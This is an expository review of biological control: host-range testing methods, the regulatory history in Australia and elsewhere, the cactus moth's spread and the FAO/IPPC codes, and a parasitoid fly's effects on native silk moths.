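Researchers have used open-field tests since at least 1963. The 2018 review of 53 years of open-field testing counted 40 studies from the 20th century and 36 published from 1999 to 2015. General surveys of what an insect would attack fell from 46% of the studies before 1995 to 11% after 1999. Most of the later studies tried to clear up confusing results from cages, often by checking whether an insect would attack a plant outdoors that it had accepted in a cage. A falsely reassuring result from an open-field test is therefore especially risky, because it may persuade a regulator to disregard an earlier warning from a cage test.

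How reassuring a result should be depends partly on the layout of the plot. Many early studies scattered a few test plants among a large stand of the weed, so the insects had little reason to leave their usual host. Surrounding a few weeds with many test plants is a harder test, but the review found only two examples, from 1963 and 2013. In the 2013 experiment, researchers placed the starthistle weevil on a row of yellow starthistle with four rows of safflower on each side. The weevil infested 54% of the starthistle plants and none of the 1,021 safflower plants.

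Finding no attacks does not prove that the risk is zero. If each plant has a probability p of being attacked, the chance that all n plants escape is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to one in a thousand gives an upper limit for p, with 99.9% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.001^(1/n)

For 300 plants the limit is about 2.3%, and for 1,021 plants it is about 0.7%. Getting it below 0.1% would take roughly 6,900 plants. The formula also assumes that each plant is an independent trial and that the experimental field resembles the places where the insect will live. Testing more plants does not correct for a field that differs from those places.

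Researchers usually run open-field tests in the agent's home region, since they cannot release an unapproved insect in the country that wants to use it. They therefore have to import that country's native plants for the test. Many countries restrict such imports, partly because a test plant could escape and become a weed. The native relatives of the target weed that matter most are often rare or difficult to grow, so they may be missing from the test that best reflects the insect's natural behaviour.

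Even when researchers can get the right plants, the plants may flower at the wrong time in the new climate. In one open-field test, a seed-feeding beetle ignored an important non-target plant. A cage test was more informative in this case because the plants flowered together, and there the beetle appeared to attack the non-target plant as much as the target.

As a practical compromise, Briese proposed testing a few key plants both in the laboratory and in the open, then using the difference in results to interpret laboratory results for all the others. This seems sensible for closely related plants, but it could mislead if a species tested only in the laboratory had an unusual scent or flowering season.

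### Scent tests for endangered plants

Some plants are too rare to use in any of these tests. In the United States, researchers need permits to collect the seeds of federally protected plants or move them between states, and the plants may not reach the right growth stage when the insects are ready. Researchers often test a more common relative instead, though it can be a poor substitute, as wavyleaf thistle was for Platte thistle.

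Park and colleagues (2024), in *Non-destructive environmental safety assessment of threatened and endangered plants in weed biological control*, tried to assess the risk to rare plants using only a plant's scent and a cut sprig. The insect was a seed-feeding weevil proposed for use against houndstongue, an invasive weed in North America. They chose four federally protected relatives of the weed and a fifth that grows in a single population in Idaho. They collected scent by putting a bag over a flowering stem, and cut flowering sprigs five centimetres long.

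In the laboratory, each female weevil entered a Y-shaped tube. The researchers could pump a different scent into each arm and place a sprig behind glass to test smell and sight separately or together. They recorded a choice if the weevil went three centimetres into one arm within five minutes. Each comparison used 20 weevils, except for one plant tested with only ten.

In tests that combined scent and sight, a single weevil chose one of the five rare, protected plants over houndstongue, and none chose the other four. The researchers then removed houndstongue and gave the weevils a choice between each protected plant and clean air. The weevils mostly went to the clean air. This result is more valuable because houndstongue was not there to draw them away from a second-best host.

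The samples were small. If none of 20 weevils chooses a plant, the true share that would choose it could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for the safflower plants. The weevils had also already fed on houndstongue flowers, which females must do before they can produce eggs, and this may have strengthened their preference for houndstongue. A scent test also can't show what a hungry weevil would do if it landed on a rare plant by accident, or whether its larvae would survive there. The method looks most useful for gathering extra evidence about plants that researchers would otherwise have to leave out.

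### Did the failures cause the reforms?

The dates only partly fit the account that scientists and governments tightened the rules after agents had harmed native plants. Downey and Paterson (2016) give a version of this account in *Encompassing the relative non-target risks from agents and their alien plant targets*. They attribute regulators' caution to notorious cases such as the cane toad and the thistle weevil, and to public fears about crops, and they include Wapshere's method among the results.

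| Date | Tests and laws | Harm and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Researchers in Australia begin to consider native plants | A researcher finds thistle weevil eggs on a native thistle in Montana |
| 1973 | US Endangered Species Act | |
| 1974 | Wapshere publishes the centrifugal method | |
| 1975 | | First sighting of a St John's wort beetle on a related ornamental in California |
| 1983 | | Howarth criticises biological control in Hawaii |
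| 1984 | Australia's Biological Control Act | |
| 1989 | South Africa's Environment Conservation Act | |
| About 1990 | Tests on the receiving country's native plants become more common | |
| 1997 | | Louda's group reports the damage to native thistles in *Science* |

The weevil probably did not prompt Wapshere's method. In 1974 it had been in the United States for only five years, and the evidence that it could reduce a native plant population came more than two decades later. The cane toad was a well-known disaster by then, but researchers could not learn from it which plants to test.

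Australia began testing agents on native plants because people worried about an unfamiliar technology, though no accident had occurred. Cullen and colleagues trace the change to the programme against skeleton weed, a pest of wheat fields, for which Wapshere proposed a rust fungus. Nobody in Australia had deliberately released a plant disease against a weed before, and the proposal caused considerable debate and led to completely new protocols. Researchers then began testing insect agents on native plants too, well before Australia's Wildlife Protection Act of 1982. The rust, released in 1971, controlled the weed very successfully and had no non-target effects.

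#### The Echium dispute

Australia's Biological Control Act of 1984 arose from a dispute over a pasture weed, *Echium plantagineum*, and had even less to do with harm to native plants. Most farmers called the weed Paterson's curse. Landcare Research's *Conflicts of interest* explains that graziers in drought-prone areas called it Salvation Jane because their animals could eat it after better pasture had died. Beekeepers also valued it. In 1972 CSIRO began looking for insects to control the weed, and by 1979 it had brought the first one into quarantine. In 1980 a small group of graziers and beekeepers went to court to stop the programme.

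The opponents mainly feared that the insects would succeed in controlling *Echium*. The legal proceedings made clear that a single landowner could halt a national programme by showing "unlawful interference with a person's use or enjoyment of land". Parliament responded with a law that allowed the government to hold an independent inquiry into a programme's costs and benefits and then give the programme legal protection. An inquiry in 1985 estimated that the benefits of controlling *Echium* outweighed the costs by 10.5 to 1, and the programme went ahead that year.

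The Act also allows an inquiry into an individual agent that might damage non-target species. But inquiries are complex and expensive, and according to Cullen and colleagues the government has used the Act for only one other weed, blackberry. The Act probably affected weed control mainly by settling who could block a programme, and did little to change how researchers tested agents.

The evidence about South Africa's Environment Conservation Act of 1989 is thinner. Hinz and colleagues list it among the laws that coincided with more testing of native plants, and attribute that testing to changing social and economic values. They do not connect the Act to any particular harmful release. The Act may have made testing stricter, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that, or that a failure led to the law.

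#### Howarth's criticism

Criticism of past releases probably had more influence from the 1980s onward. Howarth (1983), in *Classical biocontrol*, argued that regarding biological control as free of environmental risk was dangerous. People had introduced many animals to Hawaii indiscriminately in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, partly to avoid using chemicals. Howarth linked the loss of native caterpillars and other insects to the decline of the wasps and birds that fed on them. Hajek (2016) dates scientists' serious concerns about non-target effects to 1983. *Progress in risk assessment for classical biological control* credits the 1980s controversy with stimulating research that improved host-range tests in quarantine.

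Howarth's examples concerned animals, so they offered little help in choosing test plants. Practice in Hawaii also seems to have improved already. Downey and Paterson cite a 1988 review in which about 3% of the agents examined there had non-target effects, and none of that 3% had been released after 1967. Newer agents had had less time to cause noticeable damage, but it is hard to attribute the pattern to Howarth's 1983 paper.

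The effect of the 1997 report on thistles is easier to trace. Cullen and colleagues say it led Australian researchers to check old programmes for similar damage and to review whether their protocols could produce false negatives. By then researchers had been using the centrifugal method for more than 20 years. The documented harm seems to have led them to check and extend methods they had developed for other reasons.

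Regulators also remained free to accept the risks that stricter testing revealed. Van Klinken and Edwards report that at least 18 of the 125 agents released in Australia up to 1991 (14.4%) could attack non-target plants when they were released. Downey and Paterson cite a review of agents that Australia approved despite such warnings. In every case the regulators had decided that the benefits outweighed the expected damage, but they had no standard way of measuring either.

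## The cactus moth and the FAO code of conduct

A regulator who accepts a risk to non-target plants may also be accepting it for other countries, because an established agent can cross borders. The best-known example is the cactus moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, a South American insect whose larvae eat prickly pears (*Opuntia*). The moth rid Australia of a disastrous weed. People later released it on Caribbean islands, and in 1989 it turned up in Florida, where it attacks native cacti. It has since reached Texas and threatens Mexico.

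In 1995 the member countries of the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) endorsed an international code of conduct for importing and releasing biological control agents. Under the code, governments should consult neighbouring countries before a release, but compliance is voluntary.

### Success in Australia

*The renowned cactus moth, Cactoblastis cactorum* (Zimmermann, Moran and Hoffmann, first published in 2000) describes how the insect attacks cacti. A female lays 200 to 300 eggs, stacked into sticks that look like cactus spines. The larvae burrow into a pad together through a single hole, which probably helps them get past the gum the cactus secretes in defence. They then hollow out the pad.

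When the Australian campaign began, prickly pear had infested about 24 million hectares, and half of that land was too overgrown to farm. In 1925 entomologists collected cactus moth larvae in Argentina, reared them to adults and shipped about 3,000 of their eggs to Australia, a ten-week journey. Over the next nine years the campaign distributed about 2.75 billion eggs, or about 115 per infested hectare. In his 1940 history of the campaign, Dodd estimated that clearing one heavily infested hectare took about 25 million larvae, so nearly all the larvae came from moths breeding in the field. In August 1930 prickly pear grew almost unbroken along 240 kilometres of the Moonie River, and two years later 90% of it had collapsed.

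The cactus moth was never a strict specialist. It eats almost every prickly pear in its home range, while the three other known species in its genus each live on a single host. It also readily attacked North American species that were new to it. Its broad diet was harmless in Australia, which has no native cacti, and Zimmermann and colleagues call the releases there and elsewhere in the Old World "rational and safe". In South Africa, where farmers grew spineless varieties of the target cactus, entomologists assessed the likely damage to that crop before the release in the 1930s and judged it acceptable.

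### A release against native cacti

In 1957 the moth was introduced to Nevis, a small island in the eastern Caribbean, this time to control native prickly pears that were replacing grass on overgrazed pasture. It controlled them quickly, and moths from Nevis were sent to Montserrat and Antigua in 1962 and to Grand Cayman in 1970.

According to Zimmermann and colleagues, nobody contested the 1957 decision at the time or questioned the Caribbean programme until the moth had reached Florida. They think no regulator would approve such a release today. The moth put other native cacti at risk, and specialists now consider it unwise to use biological control against native plants.

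Pemberton and Liu (2007), in *Control and persistence of native Opuntia on Nevis and St. Kitts*, assessed the moth's target cacti on the first islands 50 years after the release and, as the title suggests, found them controlled but still present. The release was probably a success for the people who wanted better pasture on Nevis.

Zwölfer and Harris underestimated the thistle weevil's likely effect on native thistles. In the case of the cactus moth, by contrast, entomologists already knew that it ate many kinds of prickly pear, and it was released on Nevis to eat native cacti. More host-range testing would have added little unless someone had also asked which cacti grew in the places the moth might reach next.

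### From the Caribbean to Florida

The moth was in Puerto Rico by 1963, although accounts disagree about whether it flew there or people brought it. Zimmermann found it there in 1974 on a native cactus that was not a target.

Cuba had a serious prickly pear problem in the early 1970s but decided not to import the moth. The moth appeared there anyway in 1974. It controlled the weed well, but it also exposed Cuba to the risks of a release the country had rejected. The origin of the Cuban moths is unknown, and by 2000 nobody had studied their effect on the island's native cacti.

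Habeck and Bennett (1990) reported in a Florida state circular, *Cactoblastis cactorum Berg*, that the moth was first found in the Florida Keys in October 1989. Some researchers assumed that the moth had flown the 144 kilometres from Cuba. Zimmermann and colleagues doubted this, because in Cuba the moth was abundant only in the dry south-east, about 800 kilometres from the Keys.

Another explanation is that the moth reached Florida through the nursery trade. During the 1980s, more than 300,000 prickly pear plants a year entered Miami from the Dominican Republic. Port inspectors there found cactus moth larvae 13 times between 1981 and 1986, or about once for every 140,000 plants at that rate of import. Nobody knows how many infested plants they missed. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's extension service, cites genetic evidence that the moth entered Florida more than once, so it may have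 arrived both on its own and in shipments.

If the nursery trade did bring the moth to Florida, both plant inspection and the original decision to release the moth failed. But inspectors in Miami would have had far fewer infested plants to look for if nobody had established the moth in the Caribbean.

The moth also spread much faster in Florida than anyone would have forecast from its earlier record. It had advanced 16 to 24 kilometres in two and a half years without help in dense Australian prickly pear, and only three to six in South Africa. In Florida it moved about 576 kilometres between 1989 and 1991. Cars, trains and nursery plants may have carried it, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that moths may also fly further where cacti are sparse.

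In Florida the moth attacks all six native prickly pears, including the critically endangered semaphore cactus. One of the six, *Opuntia stricta*, was the main species the moth destroyed in Australia. Researchers in the south-eastern United States have found that *O. stricta* and another common prickly pear die more often where the moth has established, and that the survivors tend to be smaller and reproduce less. The damage to individual plants is well documented, but it does not show that either species will disappear.

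### The threat to Mexico

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that 79 prickly pear species were vulnerable: 51 found only in Mexico, nine only in the United States, and 19 in both. Mexicans have grown prickly pears for food since at least 6500 BC, and the plant appears on the national flag. Farmers grow it on about 60,000 hectares, and people also harvest wild plants for fruit, vegetables and fodder. The commercial crop was worth more than $200 million in 2022.

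Zimmermann and colleagues nonetheless warned against predicting a disaster in Mexico from what happened in Australia. The moth had failed to establish in Kenya and Pakistan, and local climate, predators and diseases could limit it in Mexico too. The moth does not kill large, tree-like prickly pears, although it can reduce their numbers by killing young plants. Australia had also helped the moth by rearing it on an enormous scale.

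A booklet funded by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was more alarming, predicting "devastating" effects in any country where prickly pears are a significant resource. It was part of a publicity campaign about the threat, which may explain the stronger wording. The IAEA's expertise is relevant because one way to fight the moth is to release males sterilised with radiation, so that wild females mate without producing offspring.

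So far, isolated outbreaks have been easier to stop than the moth's spread on the mainland. The moth reached Isla Mujeres, about ten miles off Cancún, but UF/IFAS reports that it was quickly eradicated. On the mainland, the moth turned up near Houston, Texas, in July 2017. USDA destroyed infested cacti in four counties in the summer of 2018, but by November researchers had found moths further south-west, towards Mexico.

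Between 2017 and 2022 the moth invaded more than 27,000 square kilometres of Texas, advancing by up to 47 kilometres a year. It has since slowed considerably, after reaching the thorny scrub of south Texas. Many native cactus moths live there, and the parasitoids that attack them may also be attacking the invader. This would support the earlier caution about predicting disaster, but researchers have not yet confirmed the explanation.

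Researchers have also proposed releasing a South American parasitoid wasp that attacks the cactus moth, itself a biological control agent. In December 2024, approval in North America was still pending.

### Lawful decisions with a bad regional result

| Place | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Released the moth in the 1920s | Controlled the weed, with no native cacti at risk |
| Nevis | Released it in 1957 | Controlled native prickly pears, as intended |
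| Cuba | Decided against importing it in the early 1970s | Found it in 1974 |
| Florida | Nobody approved a release there | Found it in 1989, and native cacti suffered |
| Mexico | Nobody approved a release there | An offshore outbreak, and 70 native species considered vulnerable |

No international standard for releasing agents existed in 1957, and there is no sign that the Caribbean releases broke any law. Each government was dealing with a plant on its own land. Even the current plant health treaty gives a country "sovereign authority" only over what enters its own territory, so it cannot veto a neighbour's release. A standard catalogue of weed agents lists Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands among the places where people introduced the moth, so the United States was partly involved too.

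The difficulty is that a national regulator has little reason to count harm abroad. Suppose a release brings a country a benefit B and does harm H at home. A regulator concerned only with that country would approve it when B is greater than H. For the region as a whole, the release is worthwhile only if

B > H + p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + …

Here p₁ is the chance that the agent reaches the first neighbour, H₁ is the harm it would do there, and so on for each other country. H is negative for a neighbour that gains, as Cuba may have done. For Nevis, H probably seemed small because the native cacti were the target. The possible harm in Mexico was far larger, but it did not count in a decision about pasture on Nevis.

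A country can't protect itself by refusing an agent that a neighbour approves. Suppose, for illustration, that ten neighbouring countries consider the same agent independently, and each has a 10% chance of approving it. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Stricter national screening lowers each country's chance of approving a harmful agent, but neighbouring countries also need some way to influence each other's decisions.

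### Duties under the 1995 code

The FAO Conference endorsed the code in November 1995. It appeared in February 1996 as the *Code of conduct for the import and release of exotic biological control agents*, under the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC). The IPPC is a plant health treaty with more than 180 parties, and FAO runs its secretariat. Specialists call the code ISPM 3 because it is the third of the treaty's International Standards for Phytosanitary (plant health) Measures.

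A working group drafted the code in 1991, two years after the moth reached Florida, but the timing does not show that the moth prompted it. Kairo, Cock and Quinlan, who later reviewed for FAO how the code had been used, do not mention the cactus moth. They attribute the code to growing awareness that agents could harm native plants and animals, particularly rare ones.

The code divides responsibility among four main actors:

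| Actor | Before import or release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | Prepare a dossier on the pest and the agent, including host specificity, risks to non-target species and emergency procedures | Report problems, share safety information and consider publishing the results |
| Exporter | Meet the importing country's conditions, document the agent and package it securely | Stay informed about problems with the agent |
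| Importing government | Evaluate the dossier, set conditions and consult neighbouring countries | Encourage monitoring, consider corrective action and inform those affected |
| Exporting government | See that exporters follow the importing country's rules, or the code where that country has few or none | No separate duties |

The importer's dossier is the core of the system. Under section 4.2.3, the importer should use it to analyse the agent's host specificity and "any potential hazards posed to non-target hosts". Section 4.5 adds a broader analysis of environmental risks for agents intended for release. The importer should also report laboratory tests, field observations or both to show the agent's known or probable host range.

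Under the code, testing should follow "recommended procedures" that the national authority approves, but the code does not specify which species to test or how. A country with experienced reviewers could insist on the centrifugal method and include its own native plants, while one without them might accept tests on a short list of crops.

Under Section 4.5, the importer should also describe the emergency procedures available if the agent shows "unexpected adverse properties" after release. For an insect, such a plan is probably most useful in the first months, before the population grows and spreads. The quick eradication of the moth on Isla Mujeres and the failure to contain it in Texas are consistent with this, though an island is also easier to clear than a mainland.

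Section 3.1.12 deals most directly with what went wrong in the Caribbean. The importing government should consult relevant regional organisations and "neighbouring countries within the same ecoarea" (an area with similar animals, plants and climate) to clarify and resolve conflicts of interest between countries.

If this rule had existed in 1957, it might not have been enough. Nevis is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Florida and further from Mexico, so neither is an obvious neighbour. A regional plant protection body could have passed on the warning. But the code does not specify what happens if countries disagree, and the importing government could presumably have heard the objections and released the moth anyway.

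The provisions are weakest after release. Under section 7.1.3, authorities should "encourage the monitoring" of an agent's effects on target and non-target species, but they do not have to carry out or pay for any themselves. If problems appear, section 7.1.4 says they should consider corrective action, ensure that it happens "where appropriate", and inform interested parties. These steps depend on someone noticing the problem, and a survey of pasture on Nevis would not have detected damage to cacti in Florida.

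### The 2005 revision

The treaty's members adopted a revised standard in April 2005. The current text, IPPC's *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (2017), includes small later corrections. Its main premise is that an agent "may be a potential pest itself". The cactus moth fits this description because it is useful for biological control in Australia but is a pest in Florida.

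Authorities should therefore put an agent through pest risk analysis, the procedure that plant health agencies use for unwanted insects and diseases. They estimate how likely the organism is to enter, establish and spread, and how much damage it could do, then decide on restrictions. They should finish the analysis before release at the latest. The 1995 code had already recommended similar procedures for assessing dossiers, so the change made an existing idea more formal and central.

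The revision also widened the range of effects to consider. The treaty defines a pest as something that injures plants, so a parasitoid that kills native butterflies might pass a pest risk analysis. Governments should now "also consider" broader environmental effects, and the revision gives effects on non-target invertebrates as the example. They may need to refer risks unrelated to plant health to another authority, but it is unclear who would act in a country where no other authority handles such risks.

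Several other duties became weaker:

| Subject | 1995 code | 2005 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Host range | Importer analyses host specificity and reports tests or field observations | Importer supplies available information, especially a list of confirmed hosts |
| Emergency plan | Importer should describe procedures | Importer is "encouraged" to describe them, but the authority is responsible for having plans |
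| Neighbouring countries | Authority should consult them and resolve conflicts | Authority is "encouraged" to send them details of a release that may affect them |
| Monitoring | Authority should encourage it | Authority "may monitor" the release |
| Importer's duties after release | Report problems, share safety information and consider publishing results | No separate section |

The wording on neighbours matters most for a case like the cactus moth. Consultation lets another country object, whereas a government can send details of a release after it has made its decision. The standard does allow authorities to pass those details to regional plant protection organisations, which could inform countries further away.

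Some of these differences may matter less than they appear to. Both versions consist mainly of recommendations, and a government that ignored "should" in 1995 would probably ignore "encouraged" in 2005. The formal risk analysis could also make up for the thinner dossier if the authority has the staff to do it well.

### What the voluntary code changed

In 2003 the committee revising the code asked CAB International, which itself carries out biological control projects, for an expert review. FAO helped fund the resulting study, in which Kairo and colleagues examined 104 introductions made since 1996 in 42 countries and territories. The introductions used 43 species of natural enemy against 28 pests.

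Importers had prepared dossiers or environmental assessments for at least 75 of the introductions, or 72%. They had prepared none for five, and the reviewers could not establish what had happened in most of the other cases. Among the introductions with a known answer, the share is 94%. The true figure is probably between the two, because introductions with good paperwork are easier to trace.

The reviewers also sent a questionnaire to 25 developing countries that had made introductions since 1996 but had little earlier experience running their own projects. Seventeen replied, including Antigua and Barbuda, Cuba and Mexico. Of these, 14 (82%) were aware of the code and 13 (76%) followed it at least partly, but 11 (65%) said the relevant agencies and other interested groups had poor knowledge of it.

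When asked about the code's overall effect, 46% of respondents said it had made introductions more rigorous, 27% said longer and more time-consuming, 20% said easier, and under 7% said more difficult. The code could plausibly have made introductions easier in a country that previously had no procedure, because officials and importers would know which documents to prepare.

This is reasonable evidence that the code helped some governments organise their decisions. Countries with little or no legislation also saw it as a useful guide for drafting it. But respondents were describing their own countries' compliance, and countries that ignored the code may have been less likely to reply. The review has no comparable figure for dossiers before 1996, so it cannot show how many importers would have prepared them without the code. The number of dossiers also doesn't show whether the tests in them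 were sound.

Lack of money and expertise limited what the code could achieve. In the survey, 41% of countries named a lack of technical capacity as the main constraint, and 47% had no quarantine facilities. Many countries lacked people competent to review a dossier. The dossiers generally contained little about what to do if an agent caused problems, and many releases had inadequate follow-up. The code's weakest provisions were therefore among the least well followed, although a firmer duty to monitor would not by itself have funded any monitoring.

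Kairo and colleagues credit the code with providing a mechanism for regional collaboration. In their summary, however, they do not give a figure for how often governments consulted their neighbours, or say whether anyone changed a decision as a result. The summary is therefore not enough to establish whether the code made another case like the cactus moth less likely.

The code has also influenced more detailed regional guidance. *Decision-support scheme for import and release of biological control agents*, from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), builds on ISPM 3 and the treaty's standard for pest risk analysis. Its instructions could help with the lack of practical guidelines, one of the complaints in the 2003 review.

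### A new revision

The 2005 standard has changed very little since its adoption. IPPC's *List of proposed or approved ink amendments for ISPMs* (updated April 2026) shows minor corrections in 2010 and 2017 and a general reformatting in 2015. The 2017 correction replaced the term "quarantine facility" with "quarantine station".

In 2025 EPPO proposed a larger change, a full revision (IPPC, 2026). The treaty's governing body added it to the work programme with the highest priority in March 2026, and its standards committee approved a draft specification in May. Consultation runs from 1 July to 30 September, according to a notice to Canadian customs brokers (CSCB, 2026). The specification contains instructions for the five to seven experts who will work on the revision, so the new rules do not exist yet.

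The IPPC's *Draft specification for ISPM* (2026) calls the current standard "out of date" and says countries have applied it inconsistently. Its main example is that many countries require a veterinary certificate for imported insects, sometimes in addition to the plant health certificate. They do so even though the World Organisation for Animal Health has clarified that its insect standards cover only bees and insects that transmit animal diseases.

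The committee also wants the experts to reconsider the central idea of the 2005 revision by examining whether the rules for quarantine pests suit biological control agents, and whether a deliberate import needs additional assessment. These questions are reasonable because analysts studying an accidental pest spend much of their effort estimating whether it will arrive and establish, while a classical biological control agent is meant to do both. The important uncertainties are what else the agent will attack, where it will spread, and whether the benefits justify the risk.

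The experts' tasks include setting requirements for documents on host specificity, spread, direct and indirect impacts, benefits and uncertainties, so importers may have to provide more information on all of these. The experts will also consider requirements for communication, which could cover warnings to other countries. But none of their listed tasks specifically concerns consulting neighbours before a release or monitoring an agent afterwards.

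## Parasitoids and predators released against insects

The 2005 international standard includes only a request that governments "also consider" harm to non-target invertebrates. For most of the 20th century, few people considered such harm. By the 1980s, researchers routinely used many plants to test insects proposed for weed control, but they seldom ran similar tests on wasps or flies proposed for caterpillar control. *Assessing Host Ranges for Parasitoids and Predators Used for Classical Biological Control* (Van Driesche and Reardon, 2004) reports that Australia and New Zealand had an absolute requirement to predict what such an agent would attack, but most countries did not. In the United States, the depth of the assessment depended on the importer's employer, with stricter requirements for federal staff.

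### Why testing came later than for weeds

Early entomologists often saw a broad diet as an advantage. An agent that could live on native insects would survive while the pest was scarce, and some of those native insects were pests themselves. According to *Should arthropod parasitoids and predators be subject to host range testing* (Van Driesche and Hoddle, 1997), researchers traditionally checked only that an agent attacked the pest and did not attack the pest's other parasitoids or weed-control agents.

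US law gave them little reason to do more, because Congress had written the relevant statutes to protect agriculture. *Food Webs, Risks of Alien Enemies and Reform of Biological Control* (Strong and Pemberton, 2001) explains that APHIS could refuse an insect that threatened plants, pollinators or established biological control agents. The agency had no clear authority to protect other native insects, except through an environmental law that did not cover state or private releases.

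Testing is also harder. A pest's family may include hundreds or even tens of thousands of species native to the release region. Many are known only from museum specimens, and others have no scientific name. Researchers can keep test plants as seeds or in pots, but they have to keep test insects in breeding colonies, often without knowing what the insects eat.

Even with unlimited colonies, it would be less clear which species to test. Wapshere's centrifugal method relies on plant-feeding insects keeping to related hosts, but parasitoids do so less strictly. Those that develop inside a living host have to overcome its immune system, which probably ties them to related hosts. Others feed from the outside and may choose hosts mainly by habitat. Some parasitoids of leaf-mining moths attack up to 40 species from several families, as long as the mines are on the right kind of plant and on the underside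 of the leaf. Researchers who worked outward from the pest's closest relatives could easily stop before reaching most of these hosts.

### Strong and Pemberton's proposals

Strong, an ecologist at the University of California, Davis, and Pemberton, a USDA entomologist, called for reform in *Science*. Their article, *Biological control of invading species* (2000), argued that biological control does not suit every pest and that US rules were particularly poor at protecting native invertebrates. Their 2001 chapter gave more detail:

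- Agents that eat animals should go through the same kind of petition and expert review as agents that eat plants.
- Applicants should show that the pest is serious, that biological control is an appropriate response, and that the agent is likely to be both effective and safe.
- Outside experts should review each petition, and the government should publish the petitions and reviews online.
- The people who practise biological control should not also regulate it.
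- Regulators should control the movement of agents after release, when federal oversight usually ended.

The demand for evidence of effectiveness came partly from the campaign against the Russian wheat aphid. Between 1986 and 1993, the campaign released more than 8.5 million predators and parasitoids, from 29 newly introduced species, in 16 states. Its managers chose to release as many species as possible, as quickly as possible, instead of studying them first. The limited evidence suggested that the agents had little effect on the aphid. Strong and Pemberton found very few publications that mentioned non-target effects, so the harm is unknown, but each ineffective species added some risk for no benefit.

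Other specialists wanted to move more slowly. In 1997 Van Driesche and Hoddle recommended expanding testing modestly on continents and more extensively for islands, and urged caution about making testing mandatory. They doubted that test methods for plant-feeding insects would work equally well for parasitoids. Their doubt is a good reason to develop better methods, but it does little to justify releasing an agent already known to attack a wide range of native insects.

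### A fly released against the gypsy moth

The gypsy moth, now also called the spongy moth, is a Eurasian insect whose caterpillars strip the leaves from trees. It arrived in a Boston suburb in 1868. Hand removal of its eggs and heavy spraying with arsenic compounds failed to stop it, and in 1905 USDA began a large effort to import its natural enemies. One was *Compsilura concinnata*, a parasitoid fly first released in 1906. The entomologists knew it attacked many species but were not very concerned about native ones. Introductions of the fly continued until 1986, against 13 pests in total. Researchers have reared it from at least 180 species of moths, butterflies and sawflies.

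The fly needs more than one host because it has three or four generations a year. The first can develop in gypsy moth caterpillars, but later generations have to find other species. Giant silk moths, which include North America's largest native moths, are obvious candidates because their caterpillars can take 60 days to develop and are still feeding in late summer, when other caterpillars are scarce. A gypsy moth outbreak might therefore produce large numbers of flies that then attack silk moths.

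#### The silk moth experiments

Boettner, Elkinton and Boettner (2000), in *Effects of a biological control introduction on three nontarget native species*, tested this in a Massachusetts forest. They put five newly hatched cecropia moth caterpillars on each of 100 black cherry trees and followed them until they died. None survived beyond 40 days or reached the pupal stage.

To find out what was killing the caterpillars, the researchers put out separate groups of 100 at each of the first three growth stages. They collected the survivors after about a week and reared them indoors to see which parasitoids emerged.

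| Growth stage | Caterpillars placed | Recovered and reared | Share of those killed by the fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 54 | 13% |
| Second | 100 | 40 | 27.5% |
| Third | 100 | 40 | 70% |

A caterpillar has to survive all three stages, so the fly's combined toll is

1 − (1 − 0.13)(1 − 0.275)(1 − 0.70) = 0.81

or 81%. The true toll over the whole larval period was probably higher, because a disease in the laboratory colony prevented the team from testing the last two stages.

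The fly also killed about two-thirds of the promethea moth caterpillars recovered after six to eight days outdoors. For the buck moth, which Massachusetts lists as threatened, Boettner and colleagues collected 50 wild caterpillars instead of placing their own, and the fly killed 36% of them. All 50 came from a single egg mass, so this shows that the fly attacks wild buck moths but gives little idea of the average rate.

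#### Did the fly cause the decline?

Collectors' accounts suggest that giant silk moths became much rarer in the north-eastern United States during the 20th century, but nobody had counted them systematically, so there was no earlier baseline like the one for Platte thistle in Nebraska. A 2012 assessment of the region's moths in *Conservation Matters* (News of the Lepidopterists' Society) called for research given "the absence of the quantitative data needed".

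Elkinton and Boettner estimated how many cecropia caterpillars must survive to keep a population stable. They took figures for pupal deaths in Illinois from a 1937 study and assumed that every egg and adult survived. Survival in their experiment was far too low even on that generous assumption. They concluded that no cecropia population could last long under such attack, but acknowledged that attack rates would probably fall as the moth became scarce.

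The researchers also worried that placing five caterpillars on a tree had attracted extra flies. In a later experiment with another silk moth, caterpillars placed singly were attacked less than those in groups of five, but the attack rates were still very high. The arguments against other explanations for the moths' decline are also reasonable. DDT spraying of the region's forests ended in the 1960s and the moths did not recover, total forest cover has grown, and the street lights blamed for disrupting mating were in use nationwide.

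However, the attack rate was much lower when another team repeated the experiment in the same forest 20 years later. *Reduced Compsilura concinnata parasitism of New England saturniid larvae* (Baranowski, Conroy and colleagues, 2019) reports that the fly killed six of 31 recovered cecropia caterpillars in 2017 (19%) and one of 32 in 2018 (3%). For promethea moths the rates were 1% and zero. The paper compares the cecropia results with the original 81%, but that figure combines three weeks of exposure. The original 70% for third-stage caterpillars is a fairer comparison for one week's exposure, and the drop from 70% is still very large. Disease killed many of the new caterpillars in the laboratory, which could have hidden some attacks, but the team dissected the dead ones and found no fly larvae.

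The cause of the drop is unknown. One possible cause is a fungus that kills gypsy moth caterpillars and any fly larvae inside them, which would leave fewer flies to attack silk moths. But the fungus was established in the region by the late 1980s, before the original experiments, so it could explain the drop only if its effect on the fly was delayed.

Attack rates also vary from place to place. Manderino, Tobin and Parry (2018), in *Spatially variable parasitism of giant silk moth (Saturniidae)*, put out caterpillars at 16 forest sites in New York and found rates from zero to 74%, averaging 17.7%. Silk moths remain common in part of Virginia where the fly is present, perhaps because other parasitoids kill many of the flies there. They are also still abundant on some New England islands, but surveys did not find the fly there.

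Museum and collection records provide some indirect evidence. *Are pollinating hawk moths declining in the Northeastern United States* examined records of 26 hawk moth species from 1900 to 2012. At least ten species had declined or disappeared locally, and four had increased. The fly appeared to be one factor in the declines. Such records can show that the species that declined are ones the fly was likely to attack, but they cannot rule out other causes.

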